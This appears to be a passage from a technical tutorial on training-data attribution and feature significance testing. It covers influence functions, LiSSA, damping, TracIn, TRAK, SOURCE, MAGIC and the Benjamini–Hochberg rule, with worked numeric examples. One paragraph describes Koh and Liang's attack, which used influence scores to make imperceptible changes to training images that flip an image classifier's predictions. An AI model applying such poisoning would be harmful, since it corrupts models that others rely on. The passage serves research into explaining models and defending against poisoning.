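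| Number removed | Predicted change in mean | True change in mean | Predicted change in test loss | True change in test loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +0.75 | +1.00 | −0.75 | −0.50 |
| 2 | +0.50 | +0.67 | −0.50 | −0.44 |
| 3 | +0.25 | +0.33 | −0.25 | −0.28 |
| 10 | −1.50 | −2.00 | +1.50 | +4.00 |

For the 10, the predicted rise in test loss is too small by 2.5. Part of this error comes from treating a complete removal as an infinitesimal one. Removing the 10 also removes its quarter of the total curvature, the term $\epsilon\nabla^2L$ that the derivation dropped. Restoring that term gives a curvature of $1 - 1/4 = 0.75$ and a predicted move of $-1.5/0.75 = -2$, which is exactly right. Multiplying this move by the test gradient still gives a rise of only 2, which is too small by 2 because the formula treats the test loss as a straight line. The slope of the test loss steepens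 from $-1$ at $\theta = 4$ to $-3$ at $\theta = 2$.

Both errors shrink as the dataset grows. For a mean of $n$ numbers, the predicted move is $(n-1)/n$ of the true one, so with 20,000 numbers it is 0.005% too small. The curvature of the test loss also matters less when the mean barely moves. But a large dataset does not guarantee small errors for every parameter. The information about the "under ten" weight in the hospital model came from four children, so removing one child could remove about a quarter of the curvature for that weight, however many adults the data contained. A penalty on large weights would reduce this effect by adding its own curvature.

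The error in the mean also depends on how one measures a change in weight. If only one weight changes, the weights no longer sum to one. Breheny's lecture slides, *The Jackknife*, keep the sum at one, so deleting one of $n$ points is a step of $-1/(n-1)$ instead of $-1/n$. With four numbers the step is $-1/3$, and $-1/3 \times 6$ gives the true change of $-2$. This is exact because a mean is linear in those weights, but the same adjustment does not give an exact answer for most models.

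Despite the errors, the predicted changes in test loss are in the same order as the true ones. The predictions therefore correctly identify which training number helped most, but they are badly wrong about how much it helped. Judging by similarity to 5 would give the wrong answer to both questions. The closest training number is 3, but removing it lowers the test loss, and the most helpful number is 10, which is the farthest away.

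The four predicted changes in test loss add up to zero. They always do at a minimum of the training loss, because the training gradients cancel there, and Jaeckel's memo proves the corresponding result for estimates in general. So if one training example counts as helpful to a prediction, at least one other must count as harmful. Unlike SHAP scores, influence scores do not divide up a prediction, so they are not shares of the credit for it.

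### Computing influence without inverting the Hessian

Inverting the Hessian means dividing by a number when the model has one parameter, but with $p$ parameters the Hessian has $p^2$ entries, and forming and inverting it takes on the order of $np^2 + p^3$ operations. Koh and Liang's logistic regression for all ten handwritten digits had 7,840 parameters, so its Hessian had about 61 million entries. The Hessian of a network with a million parameters would have a trillion entries.

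The formula never needs the inverse by itself, only its product with a gradient. Because $H$ is symmetric, one can first compute

$$s_{\text{test}} = H^{-1}\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)$$

and then take the product of $-s_{\text{test}}$ with each training gradient. That requires one expensive calculation for each prediction, followed by a cheap one for each training example. Grosse and colleagues describe this order of work as one of the main computational advantages over retraining.

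Both of Koh and Liang's solvers use Hessian-vector products to find $s_{\text{test}}$. For a vector $v$, the product $Hv$ is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along $v$. A method that Pearlmutter published in 1994 computes this product exactly, rather than approximating it from the gradients at two nearby points, with about as much computation as a gradient requires. Automatic differentiation software can apply the method from the loss alone, without storing the Hessian.

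Conjugate gradients, one of the two solvers, turns the inversion into a search for a minimum. The vector $t$ that minimises

$$\tfrac12 t^\top H t - v^\top t$$

satisfies $Ht = v$, so it equals $H^{-1}v$. The algorithm improves its guess step by step, choosing each new direction so that it does not undo earlier progress. An exact answer can take $p$ steps, but far fewer usually give a good approximation. The drawback is that every step requires a Hessian-vector product over the whole training set, at a cost of about $np$ operations.

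The other solver, an algorithm called LiSSA, replaces the inverse with a series. For a number $h$ between 0 and 2,

$$\frac{1}{h} = 1 + (1-h) + (1-h)^2 + \dots$$

If $h$ is 0.5, the running total goes 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and approaches 2. The same series works for a matrix whose curvatures all lie in that range, and one can build up its product with $v$ recursively. Start with $r_0 = v$, and at each step draw a random training example $z_j$ and compute

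$$r_j = v + \bigl(I - \nabla^2 L(z_j,\hat\theta)\bigr)\,r_{j-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The Hessian of one random example is a very noisy substitute for $H$, but it equals $H$ on average, so the expected result approaches $H^{-1}v$ as the steps continue. Repeating the whole procedure a few times and averaging reduces the noise. If the curvature of some examples is too large for the series to converge, the user has to scale down the loss, and choosing the scale can take trial and error.

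Koh and Liang found this much faster than conjugate gradients. On the ten-digit task they used 5,000 steps and 10 repeats, or 50,000 single-example products. The training set had 55,000 examples, so the whole estimate took less arithmetic than one step of conjugate gradients. With $t$ steps and $r$ repeats, scoring every training example for one prediction takes on the order of $np + rtp$ operations.

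Both solvers are harder to use with neural networks. Grosse and colleagues note that conjugate gradients is less common there because it must process the full training set at every step, while LiSSA can use small batches. But LiSSA often needs thousands of steps for an accurate result, and each step takes at least as much computation as a gradient. Both methods also require the gradient of every candidate training example, usually recomputed for each new query. For language models, Grosse and colleagues therefore replaced the iterative solver with an approximation to the Hessian that is easy to invert.

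### Changing a training example

An influence function can also estimate what would happen if a training example had different content, for instance a corrected label or another word in a sentence. Think of the edit as moving weight from the original example $z$ to the altered example $z_\delta$. The estimated change in the parameters is the difference between two influences:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{edited}} - \hat\theta \approx -\frac1n H^{-1}\bigl(\nabla L(z_\delta,\hat\theta) - \nabla L(z,\hat\theta)\bigr)$$

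If the 10 in the earlier data becomes a 6, the gradient changes from $-6$ to $-2$. The formula predicts that the mean will move by $-4/4 = -1$, and the true mean falls from 4 to 3. This time the estimate is exact because the total weight and the curvature stay the same. The loss for the test point at 5 is predicted to rise by 1 but actually rises by 1.5, because the test loss is still curved.

The edit itself does not have to be small. What has to be small is the weight that moves from one version of the example to the other, so the formula can handle a flipped label or a substituted word. For small changes to continuous features, one can go further and take the derivative with respect to the features of the training example:

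$$-\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_x\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$$

This calculation gives a score for each feature of $z$, up to a factor of $1/n$, and it pointed to the "under ten" feature in the hospital data. The scores are a kind of feature attribution, but they apply to a training patient's record rather than to that of the patient whose prediction needs explaining.

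An attacker can use the same scores to decide how to tamper with training data. Koh and Liang repeatedly nudged the pixels of a training image in the direction that would most increase the loss on a chosen test image, retraining the last layer of the dog-and-fish network after each nudge. The changes were too small for a person to see. Each attack targeted a single test image and used its own altered training set. Altering one of the 1,800 training images flipped the network's answer on 335 (57%) of the 591 test images it had originally classified correctly, and altering ten flipped all but one. These attacks needed only a useful direction from the formula, so they do not show that it accurately predicts how much the loss will change.

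### The assumptions, and how neural networks break them

The derivation assumes that the parameters are at a true minimum of the training loss and that this loss is strictly convex and twice differentiable. Strict convexity means there is only one minimum, and the version used here also requires the loss to curve upwards in every direction there, so that the Hessian has an inverse. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) derives the formula from the implicit function theorem under slightly stronger conditions. The theorem guarantees that the minimum moves smoothly when the weight of an example changes by a small enough amount. A logistic regression with a penalty on large weights satisfies these conditions if training continues until the loss stops falling. The derivation also assumes that the change in the example's weight is small.

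People usually stop training a neural network before it reaches a minimum, to save computation or to avoid overfitting. One of Koh and Liang's image networks had still not converged after 500,000 steps, and another 500,000 reduced its training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. The average gradient $g$ is then not zero. A Newton step, which jumps to the minimum of a quadratic approximation to the loss, would move the parameters by approximately

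$$-H^{-1}g - \epsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

where $\hat\theta$ now stands for the parameters at which training stopped. The first part is the effect of finishing the training, and it is the same whichever example $z$ is. The second part is the usual influence. So comparisons between training examples can still make sense, even though the formula no longer gives the full difference between the current model and a retrained one.

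The loss of a neural network is also non-convex. It can have many minima, and which one training finds depends on the random starting parameters. In a large network, the parameters can also move in some directions without changing the loss. For example, if we write the mean of the four numbers as $a + b$ and train both parameters, raising $a$ and lowering $b$ by the same amount changes nothing. The curvature in that direction is therefore zero, and the Hessian has no inverse. At an unfinished or non-convex point, the loss can also curve downwards in some directions. The formula then moves the parameters the wrong way in those directions, because the point of zero gradient is a maximum along them rather than a minimum.

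The requirement of two derivatives fails at the kinks in ReLU units, where the two straight pieces meet. Koh and Liang studied the problem on a support vector machine with the hinge loss $\max(0, 1-s)$, where $s$ is large when the model is confidently right. The loss falls in a straight line until $s$ reaches 1 and is zero from there on. Its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it does not exist, so it contains no information about how near an example is to the flat part. The formula simply extends the slope and greatly overestimates the example's influence. Koh and Liang's remedy is to keep the trained weights but replace the hinge with a smooth curve when calculating influence:

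$$t\log\bigl(1+e^{(1-s)/t}\bigr)$$

As $t$ approaches zero, this curve approaches the original hinge.

Removing a single example is usually a small change to a large dataset, but removing a group may not be. The formula estimates the effect of removing a group by adding up the individual effects. For the four numbers, the predicted effect of removing both the 3 and the 10 is $0.25 - 1.5 = -1.25$. The remaining numbers, 1 and 2, have a mean of 1.5, so the true change is $-2.5$, twice as large. Koh and Liang left open how to measure the influence of a group such as all the patients from one hospital.

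### Damping

When the Hessian has no usable inverse, the standard fix is damping, which adds a small positive constant $\lambda$ to its diagonal and uses $(H + \lambda I)^{-1}$ in place of $H^{-1}$. This raises the curvature in every direction by $\lambda$. Koh and Liang used $\lambda = 0.01$ for their unconverged network. A curvature of $-0.005$ would then become $+0.005$, but one of $-0.02$ would stay negative, so $\lambda$ has to exceed the magnitude of the most negative curvature.

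In the example with $a + b$, a damping of 0.01 makes the Hessian invertible. The formula then predicts that removing the 10 lowers $a + b$ by about 1.49, split equally between the two parameters. The single-parameter model gives 1.5, so damping barely changes the estimate here.

Damping introduces more error in directions that are nearly flat but do matter. Without damping, a curvature of 0.001 multiplies the gradient in that direction by 1,000, but with $\lambda = 0.01$ the factor is only about 91. Damping hardly changes the factor for a direction with a curvature of 1. It can therefore change both the scores of the training examples and their order. The examples most likely to drop in the ranking are unusual ones like the four children, whose influence comes from directions in which few other records vary.

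Damping also makes the solvers faster. In a direction with a curvature of 0.001, the exact inverse is 1,000, but the first 1,000 terms of LiSSA's series add up to only about 632. With $\lambda = 0.01$ added, 1,000 terms give a practically exact answer to the damped problem. Stopping the series early has a similar effect to damping because it understates the inverse most in the flattest directions. Bae and colleagues cite a proof that stopping early amounts to adding more damping, so the damping in a LiSSA estimate can be stronger than the value the user chose.

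Researchers often use damping and also replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton Hessian. This matrix treats the network's outputs as linear in the parameters around the current parameter values, and keeps only the curvature of the loss as a function of those outputs. For the usual losses this curvature is never negative, so damping with any positive $\lambda$ makes the matrix invertible. Bae and colleagues use the Gauss–Newton Hessian, as do Grosse and colleagues.

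Adding $\lambda$ also changes what the formula estimates. Bae and colleagues show that the damped formula approximates retraining from the current parameters with an extra penalty

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2$$

on moving away from them. For a neural network the result can differ considerably from training a new model without the example, which is why retraining experiments have found large mismatches.

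## Other ways to trace a prediction to training examples

Inverting the Hessian is the hardest step in computing influence functions for a neural network. Several other methods score training examples without this step. They also differ in which model they describe. Two training runs on the same data produce different models because the starting parameters and the order of the examples are usually random.

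Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, separate the two sources of error. Let $f(w)$ be the output of a model trained with weights $w$ on its examples, and let $\hat f(w)$ be a prediction of that output. Averaged over the randomness of training, the squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat f(w)-f(w))^2\bigr] = \bigl(\hat f(w)-\mathbb{E}[f(w)]\bigr)^2 + \mathrm{Var}[f(w)]$$

A method that uses only the data cannot reduce the variance term, so at best it predicts the average model that the training procedure would produce. To study one particular model, a researcher has to fix the starting parameters and the order of the data, which makes the variance zero. A patient who received a wrong prediction would want to know about the model that made it, but the average is more useful to a hospital that plans to clean its records and retrain, because it will get a new model anyway.

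### TracIn

TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds up what a training example did to the test loss during training. A gradient step on example $z$ moves the parameters by $-\eta\nabla L(z,\theta)$, where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. For a small step, this lowers the test loss by about $\eta$ times the product of the two gradients. Following every step would be expensive, so the practical version uses $C$ saved copies of the model, called checkpoints:

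$$\sum_{k=1}^{C}\eta_k\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\theta_k)^\top\,\nabla L(z,\theta_k)$$

A positive score means training on $z$ helped. The formula assumes the checkpoints represent the steps between them, and it doesn't account for how later steps change the effect of earlier ones.

The mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 shows why that is a problem. Once training has reached the mean of 4, the gradient is $-6$ for the 10 and $-1$ for the test point at 5. Each further checkpoint adds $6\eta$ to the score of the 10, even though the model has stopped changing and the effect of removing the 10 stays the same. The size of a TracIn score therefore depends on how long training ran.

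TracIn follows the training run that produced a model, so it describes that particular model. But it measures what happened in that run, which can differ from what would have happened without a given example. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) say it is unclear how TracIn relates to the effect of removing an example, but note that it has been used successfully to find mislabelled examples and choose data for fine-tuning.

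### Representer points

Representer points add up to the prediction, unlike influence scores. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, describe this 2018 method as decomposing a prediction into weighted similarities between learned features. The method treats all layers before a network's last layer as fixed. Those layers turn example $i$ into a vector $h_i$, which the last layer multiplies by weights $v$ to give a score $s_i = v^\top h_i$.

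Suppose that training minimises the average loss plus a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert v\rVert^2$. At the minimum the gradient with respect to $v$ is zero, and solving for $v$ gives

$$v=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i h_i,\qquad \alpha_i=-\frac{1}{\lambda n}\,\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial s_i}$$

The score for a test input is then

$$s_{\text{test}}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,h_i^\top h_{\text{test}}$$

Each term is the contribution of one training example. It is large if the example resembles the test input in the network's features and the model still fits the example badly, because changing the score of a well-fitted example barely changes its loss.

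This account is exact for the particular model being explained if the last layer is at a minimum of the penalised loss. If training stopped early, one can train that layer further, but the explanation then applies to a slightly different model. An example's contribution also differs from the effect of removing it, because retraining without the example would change the other coefficients and, if the whole model is retrained, the features as well.

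### Datamodels and TRAK

Datamodels apply LIME's recipe to the training set. A researcher draws many random subsets of the training data, trains a model on each, and records each model's output on the test input. A linear regression then predicts the output from which examples were in the subset $S$:

$$\hat f(S)=\beta_0+\sum_{i\in S}\beta_i$$

The coefficient $\beta_i$ is the score of example $i$. The method computes these scores without gradients or Hessians and does not require training to have converged. Its main assumption is that the effects of examples add up. This assumption can fail when two records are nearly identical. Removing one changes little because the other remains, but removing both may change the prediction a lot.

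Because each training run has its own random start, datamodels describe the average model trained on part of the data. The model that someone wants explained may not be among those used in the regression. The obstacle to using datamodels is the amount of training they require, which Bae and colleagues consider often impractical for modern networks.

TRAK, which Park and colleagues proposed in 2023, is a cheap approximation. It replaces the network with a linear function of its parameters around their trained values, which turns a classifier into a kind of logistic regression with gradients as its features. It then compresses each gradient with a random projection, a multiplication by a random matrix that shortens the vector while roughly preserving products between vectors. If $\phi_i$ is the compressed gradient of the model's output on training example $i$, and $p_i$ is the probability that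 the model gives to the correct answer, the score is

$$\phi_{\text{test}}^\top\Bigl(\sum_{j}\phi_j\phi_j^\top\Bigr)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i)$$

The matrix in brackets replaces the Hessian and is small enough to invert. TRAK assumes that the linear version of the network responds to changes in the data much as the network would. Averaging over several trained models brings the estimate closer to the average model's response. With $k$ models, $N$ training examples and $n$ test inputs, TRAK needs $k(N+n)$ gradients. It can store the compressed training gradients and reuse them for new test inputs.

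### The linear datamodeling score

Researchers usually compare these methods using the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which the ContextCite paper applied to sentences deleted from a prompt. For training data, researchers retrain the model on random subsets. They predict each retrained model's output by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in its subset, or by subtracting the scores of those left out. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between the predicted and true outputs, which compares only their order. It is 1 if the orders match, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. Researchers then average the LDS over many test inputs.

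The four numbers have only six subsets of two, so all of them can be calculated. The influence function predicted that removing 1, 2, 3 or 10 would change the test loss by −0.75, −0.50, −0.25 or +1.50, respectively. The full model's test loss was 0.5, so adding the changes for removing 1 and 10 gives a predicted loss of 0.5 − 0.75 + 1.50 = 1.25 for a model trained on 2 and 3. Its true loss is 3.13, because the mean of 2 and 3 is 2.5 and the test point is at 5.

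| Numbers kept | Predicted test loss | True test loss | Predicted rank | True rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3, 10 | −0.75 | 1.13 | 1 | 3 |
| 2, 10 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 10 | −0.25 | 0.13 | 3 | 1 |
| 2, 3 | 1.25 | 3.13 | 4 | 4 |
| 1, 3 | 1.50 | 4.50 | 5 | 5 |
| 1, 2 | 1.75 | 6.13 | 6 | 6 |

The squared differences in rank add up to 8, so the correlation is $1-\frac{6\times 8}{6\times 35}=0.77$. It is high mainly because the influence function correctly predicts that models without the 10 do worse. But the influence function puts the three subsets containing the 10 in exactly the reverse order, and three of its predicted losses are negative, which is impossible for a squared error.

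Two published LDS scores may also be measured against different ground truths. Bae and colleagues retrain on each subset between 5 and 100 times and average the outputs, so their LDS tests predictions of that average. Ilyas and Engstrom fix all the randomness in training and test predictions about a single model.

The LDS is only indirect evidence of how well a method identifies the single patient who caused a prediction. When Bae and colleagues removed only one example at a time, the score dropped sharply for every method they tried. Noise from retraining can hide the effect of removing one example, so the ground truth is also unreliable in this case. They therefore ran a second test. They removed the examples that a method ranked highest, retrained the model, and checked whether a correct prediction became wrong.

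### Unrolling the training run

An influence function asks how the minimum of the loss would move. Unrolling asks how the parameters at the end of training would move, whether or not they are at a minimum. Each training step is a calculation that one can differentiate, so the effect of an example can be followed through all the later steps. With batches of $B$ examples and $T$ steps, removing $z$ changes the final parameters by approximately

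$$\sum_{k\,:\,z\in\text{batch }k}\frac{\eta_k}{B}\;J_{T-1}\cdots J_{k+1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta_k),\qquad J_j=I-\eta_jH_j$$

Here $H_j$ is the Hessian of the batch loss at step $j$. The method doesn't require inverting a matrix. The factor $J_j$ shrinks the effect in directions where the loss curves steeply, because training quickly corrects disturbances there. It leaves the effect almost unchanged in flat directions.

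Suppose we train an estimate of the mean of the four numbers, starting at 0, with a learning rate of 0.1 and all four numbers in each batch. After two steps the estimate is 0.76. Unrolling predicts that giving the 10 a weight of zero would lower this estimate by 0.465, and the true drop is 0.471. The influence function predicts a drop of 2.31, about five times too large, because it assumes that training has finished.

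If training continues until it reaches the mean of 4, the two methods agree. Each late step contributes −0.15 to the effect of removing the 10, and every later step multiplies that contribution by 0.9. The total is $-0.15\times(1+0.9+0.81+\dots)=-1.5$, which equals the influence function's result. TracIn's total keeps growing because it doesn't shrink earlier contributions in this way.

Ordinary unrolling has to keep the parameters from every step in memory. Bae and colleagues knew of no exact application to a model with more than 300,000 parameters before their work. Their method, SOURCE, divides training into a few segments and assumes that the gradients and Hessians within a segment vary randomly around a constant average, independently from step to step. For a segment of $K$ steps, an influence function's factor of $1/\sigma$ in a direction with curvature $\sigma$ becomes

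$$\frac{1-e^{-\eta K\sigma}}{\sigma}$$

With a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps, this is almost exactly 1 for a curvature of 1, the same as the inverse. For a curvature of 0.001, it is about 10, while the inverse is 1,000. Damping with $\lambda = 1/(\eta K)=0.1$ would give nearly the same results, so the length of training determines a damping value that users of influence functions otherwise have to choose by hand.

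SOURCE can also handle training in stages, such as pretraining followed by fine-tuning. It multiplies the effect of data from an early stage by $e^{-\eta K\sigma}$ for each later segment. In the same example, this factor is about 0.00005 for a curvature of 1 and 0.99 for a curvature of 0.001, so the remaining effect is almost entirely in directions of low curvature.

Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints, so SOURCE takes about six times as much computation as an influence function with the same Hessian approximation. With checkpoints from a single run, SOURCE had a higher LDS than TracIn, TRAK and influence functions on tasks from tabular regression to language modelling. Influence functions beat TracIn on models trained close to convergence, but did worse than TracIn on two noisy datasets with only three passes of training. SOURCE estimates an average over batch orders from a fixed starting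 point, so its scores describe something between one model and the average model. Averaging the scores over runs with different starting points makes them describe the average model.

### MAGIC

MAGIC computes the unrolled derivative exactly, for one model. It starts from the gradient of the test loss at the end of training and works backwards, adding up the effect of every example's weight at each step. Storing every intermediate model would take too much memory. *GUILD* (2026), which applies MAGIC to imitation learning, explains that the algorithm saves only some checkpoints and reruns the training steps between them to recover the others as needed.

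Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random sets of 1% of the training data. On a small image network, MAGIC's predicted losses had a correlation of 0.96 with the true losses, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. On Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC reached 0.97, while the other methods did no better than guessing. Its predictions were also close in value to the true losses. Accuracy fell as the share of data removed grew towards 20%, as expected from a linear approximation.

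Part of that gap comes from what the test measured. TRAK and an influence function with an approximate Hessian estimate effects on the average model, but the test scored them on one model with its randomness fixed. MAGIC used the complete record of that model's training.

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that shares an author with MAGIC, found somewhat lower accuracy for MAGIC on images. MAGIC scored 0.91 with 1% of the images removed and 0.78 with 5% removed, averaged over ten runs. On a language model fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from short stories, it scored above 0.99 at both removal levels.

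MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for each test input, which takes three to five times as long as training the model. For the image network, this took 15 minutes on one graphics processor. TRAK and the approximate influence function took 20 to 100 times as long for a single test input, but their running time barely increases with more inputs. Explaining 1,000 predictions with MAGIC would take more than ten days.

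Chen and colleagues tried to reduce this computation by running the backward pass on weighted mixtures of test inputs and reconstructing the individual scores. For 500 images, their best method had an LDS of 0.34 with 50 passes and 0.45 with 100, compared with 0.91 for the full 500. The 50-pass result is better than the 0.22 from running MAGIC on only the first 50 images, but using a tenth of the passes still loses well over half of the accuracy.

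MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's weight causes only a small change in the derivative. Many standard training routines are not smooth, and finding a smooth variant can take work. Ilyas and Engstrom found that it is often enough to train for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point, but MAGIC then leaves out the influence of the data used in those steps. So MAGIC may not be able to explain an existing model unless its developers trained it in a suitable way and kept the records.

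### Errors in trajectory-based attribution

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, examined why methods that follow the training run make mistakes. They removed one example from one training step, reran the rest of the training exactly as before, and compared the change in loss with the unrolled estimate. They attribute the errors to three sources:

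- The formula may not match the actual training procedure, above all the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates.
- The formula uses a straight-line approximation.
- Rounding and small irregularities in the hardware make even exact reruns differ slightly. This part was relatively small.

Existing formulas assume stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which steps directly against the gradient of a batch. Most modern models use AdamW, which rescales each parameter's step using running averages of its past gradients. Deng and colleagues derived a version of unrolling for AdamW and measured the rank correlation with the true effects, here at the highest and lowest learning rates for each model:

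| Model | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected network, digits | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Fully connected network, digits | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
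| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Matching the optimiser helped in every case, but the largest percentage gain, 500%, only took the convolutional network from 0.015 to 0.090, which is still close to useless. After the correction, nearly all the remaining error came from the straight-line estimate of the parameter change. That error grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps between the removed example and the end of training.

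Liu and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Deng's, later compared the AdamW formula with MAGIC on GPT-2. The AdamW formula had a correlation of 0.845, compared with 0.833 for MAGIC, and took less time. The small difference in correlation is weak evidence that the AdamW formula is more accurate, because the team was testing its own method and removed only 50 sequences, one at a time.

Deng and colleagues recommend matching the formula to the optimiser and, when choosing training data, looking only a few steps ahead. In their digit experiments, the best number of steps was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01 and 25 at 0.0001. They also derived an estimate of each example's error that needs no retraining, and its rank correlation with the true error was between 0.83 and 0.89. This estimate may be the most useful of the remedies for explaining a finished model, because the model's learning rate and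 length of training can no longer be changed. Deng and colleagues tested it only on small digit classifiers.

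## How significance tests decide which input features mattered

LIME, SHAP and influence functions score every feature or training example, and users must decide which scores are large enough to take seriously. Significance tests replace that judgment with a fixed rule. In the framework of Burns and colleagues, a feature is important if the model's output for the real input is surprising compared with its outputs when that feature takes substitute values. The tests produce a list of important features and are designed to keep its false discovery rate (FDR) below a chosen level.

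### The null hypothesis

Let $f$ be the model and $x$ the input. The user chooses a set $S$ of features to test together, such as one column of a table, one word or a patch of pixels. The user also chooses a replacement distribution $Q(X_S \mid X_{-S})$, which generates new values for the features in $S$ given all the others. A test statistic $T$ converts the model's output into a number, where large values count as surprising. To look for features that raise a patient's predicted risk, $T$ can be the predicted risk.

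Write $X$ for a real input and $\tilde X$ for the same input with the features in $S$ redrawn from $Q$. The null hypothesis is

$$H_0:\quad \Pr\bigl[T(f(X))>u\bigr]\;\le\;\Pr\bigl[T(f(\tilde X))>u\bigr]\quad\text{for every } u$$

Under the null hypothesis, the statistic for a real input is no more likely to exceed any given level than the statistic for a redrawn one. Many distributions satisfy this condition. The tests use the boundary case, called the point null, in which the two distributions are equal, because they can sample from it by redrawing. Large values are more likely under the point null than in any other case the null hypothesis allows, so a p-value calculated under it is, if anything, too large for the other cases.

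Under this definition, a feature's importance depends on the other features in the input. For example, the earlier model outputs 1 if features A and B are both present and 0 otherwise. If B is absent from an input, replacing A cannot change the output, so A cannot be important for that input.

Statisticians usually define importance through conditional independence. A feature $X_j$ is unimportant for an outcome $Y$ if it carries no further information about $Y$ once all the other features are known:

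$$H_0:\quad Y \perp\!\!\!\perp X_j \mid X_{-j}$$

Testing the model's output $\hat Y$ instead of $Y$ is not useful because practically every feature would count as important. Once the other features are fixed, $\hat Y$ is a function of $X_j$ alone, so the two are independent only if that function is constant. For a model that outputs $5x_1 + 0.000001x_2$, the null hypothesis of independence is false even for $x_2$, despite its tiny coefficient.

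The same approach can test claims about a model's general behaviour. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) gives the example of a null hypothesis that a text generator exceeds 100 words at most 20% of the time when asked to summarise a famous novel. An algorithm sends the model a limited number of queries and reports the hypotheses it rejects.

### The Interpretability Randomization Test

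Burns and colleagues propose two tests. The slower one, the Interpretability Randomization Test (IRT), has four steps.

1. Run the model on the real input and compute $t = T(f(x))$.
2. For each feature or group of features, draw $K$ substitutes from $Q$, leave the rest of the input alone, run the model on each altered input, and compute the statistics $\tilde t^{(1)}, \dots, \tilde t^{(K)}$.
3. Compute a p-value from the number of redraws that match or exceed the real statistic:

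$$\hat p=\frac{1}{K+1}\left(1+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}\bigl[\tilde t^{(k)}\ge t\bigr]\right)$$

4. Apply the Benjamini–Hochberg rule to the p-values of all the features tested.

Suppose a model gives a patient a 62% risk of returning to hospital. The user redraws the patient's length of stay 99 times, and the predicted risk is 62% or more for 3 of those draws. The p-value is $(1+3)/(99+1) = 0.04$.

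The formula is valid because, under the point null, the real statistic is one more draw from the distribution that produced the 99 others. All 100 positions in the ranking are then equally likely, so the chance that the real statistic is among the top four is 4%. Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator counts the real input as one of the draws. Without the added 1s, a feature that no redraw matched would get a p-value of zero, which 99 draws cannot justify. If the model ignores a feature, every redraw gives the same output as the real input, so all 99 count as matches and the p-value is 1.

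Now suppose the user tests five features with a target FDR of 20%. The Benjamini–Hochberg rule compares the $i$-th smallest p-value with $i \times 0.2/5$:

| Rank | p-value | Limit | At or below the limit? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.04 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.08 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.12 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.16 | No |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.20 | No |

The rule keeps the first three features, whereas a cut-off of 0.05 would keep only two. The rule can also keep a feature whose p-value is above its own limit. This would happen if the second p-value were 0.09, because the third p-value is within its limit.

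The number of redraws limits what the test can find, because the smallest possible p-value with $K$ redraws is $1/(K+1)$. With the 127 hospital features and a 20% target, a feature that passes alone needs a p-value of at most $0.2/127 = 0.0016$. With 99 redraws the smallest p-value is 0.01, so at least seven features would have to reach it for any to pass. Finding one feature alone takes 634 redraws of each feature, or about 80,000 model runs for one patient. That takes little compute for a logistic regression but is impractical for images or text when each substitute comes from a large generative model. Burns and colleagues call thousands of such runs per feature intractable.

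If $T$ is the predicted risk, the test detects only features that raise the risk. A two-sided version also uses the other tail of the redrawn outputs, so it can detect features that lower the risk.

### The One-Shot Feature Test

The faster test, the One-Shot Feature Test (OSFT), redraws each feature only once. It computes the difference between the real statistic and the redrawn one:

$$z_i = t - \tilde t_i$$

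Under the point null, the real and redrawn statistics could trade places without changing anything, so $z_i$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. If the feature raised the output, $z_i$ tends to be positive. Large negative differences therefore indicate how many of the large positive ones probably arose by chance. The test finds the smallest threshold $z^*$ for which

$$\frac{1+\#\{i: z_i\le -z^*\}}{\#\{i: z_i\ge z^*\}}\;\le\;\alpha$$

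where $\alpha$ is the target FDR, and reports every feature with $z_i \ge z^*$.

Suppose a researcher tests 12 patches and gets differences of 3.1, 2.4, 2.0, 1.7, 1.5, 1.2, 0.9, 0.3, 0.1, −0.2, −0.4 and −1.0. Six differences reach a threshold of 1.2 and none is below −1.2, so the ratio is $(1 + 0)/6 = 0.17$. Lowering the threshold to 0.9 adds one more patch, but one difference is now below −0.9, so the ratio rises to $(1 + 1)/7 = 0.29$. Lower thresholds give even higher ratios. With a 20% target, the researcher reports six patches.

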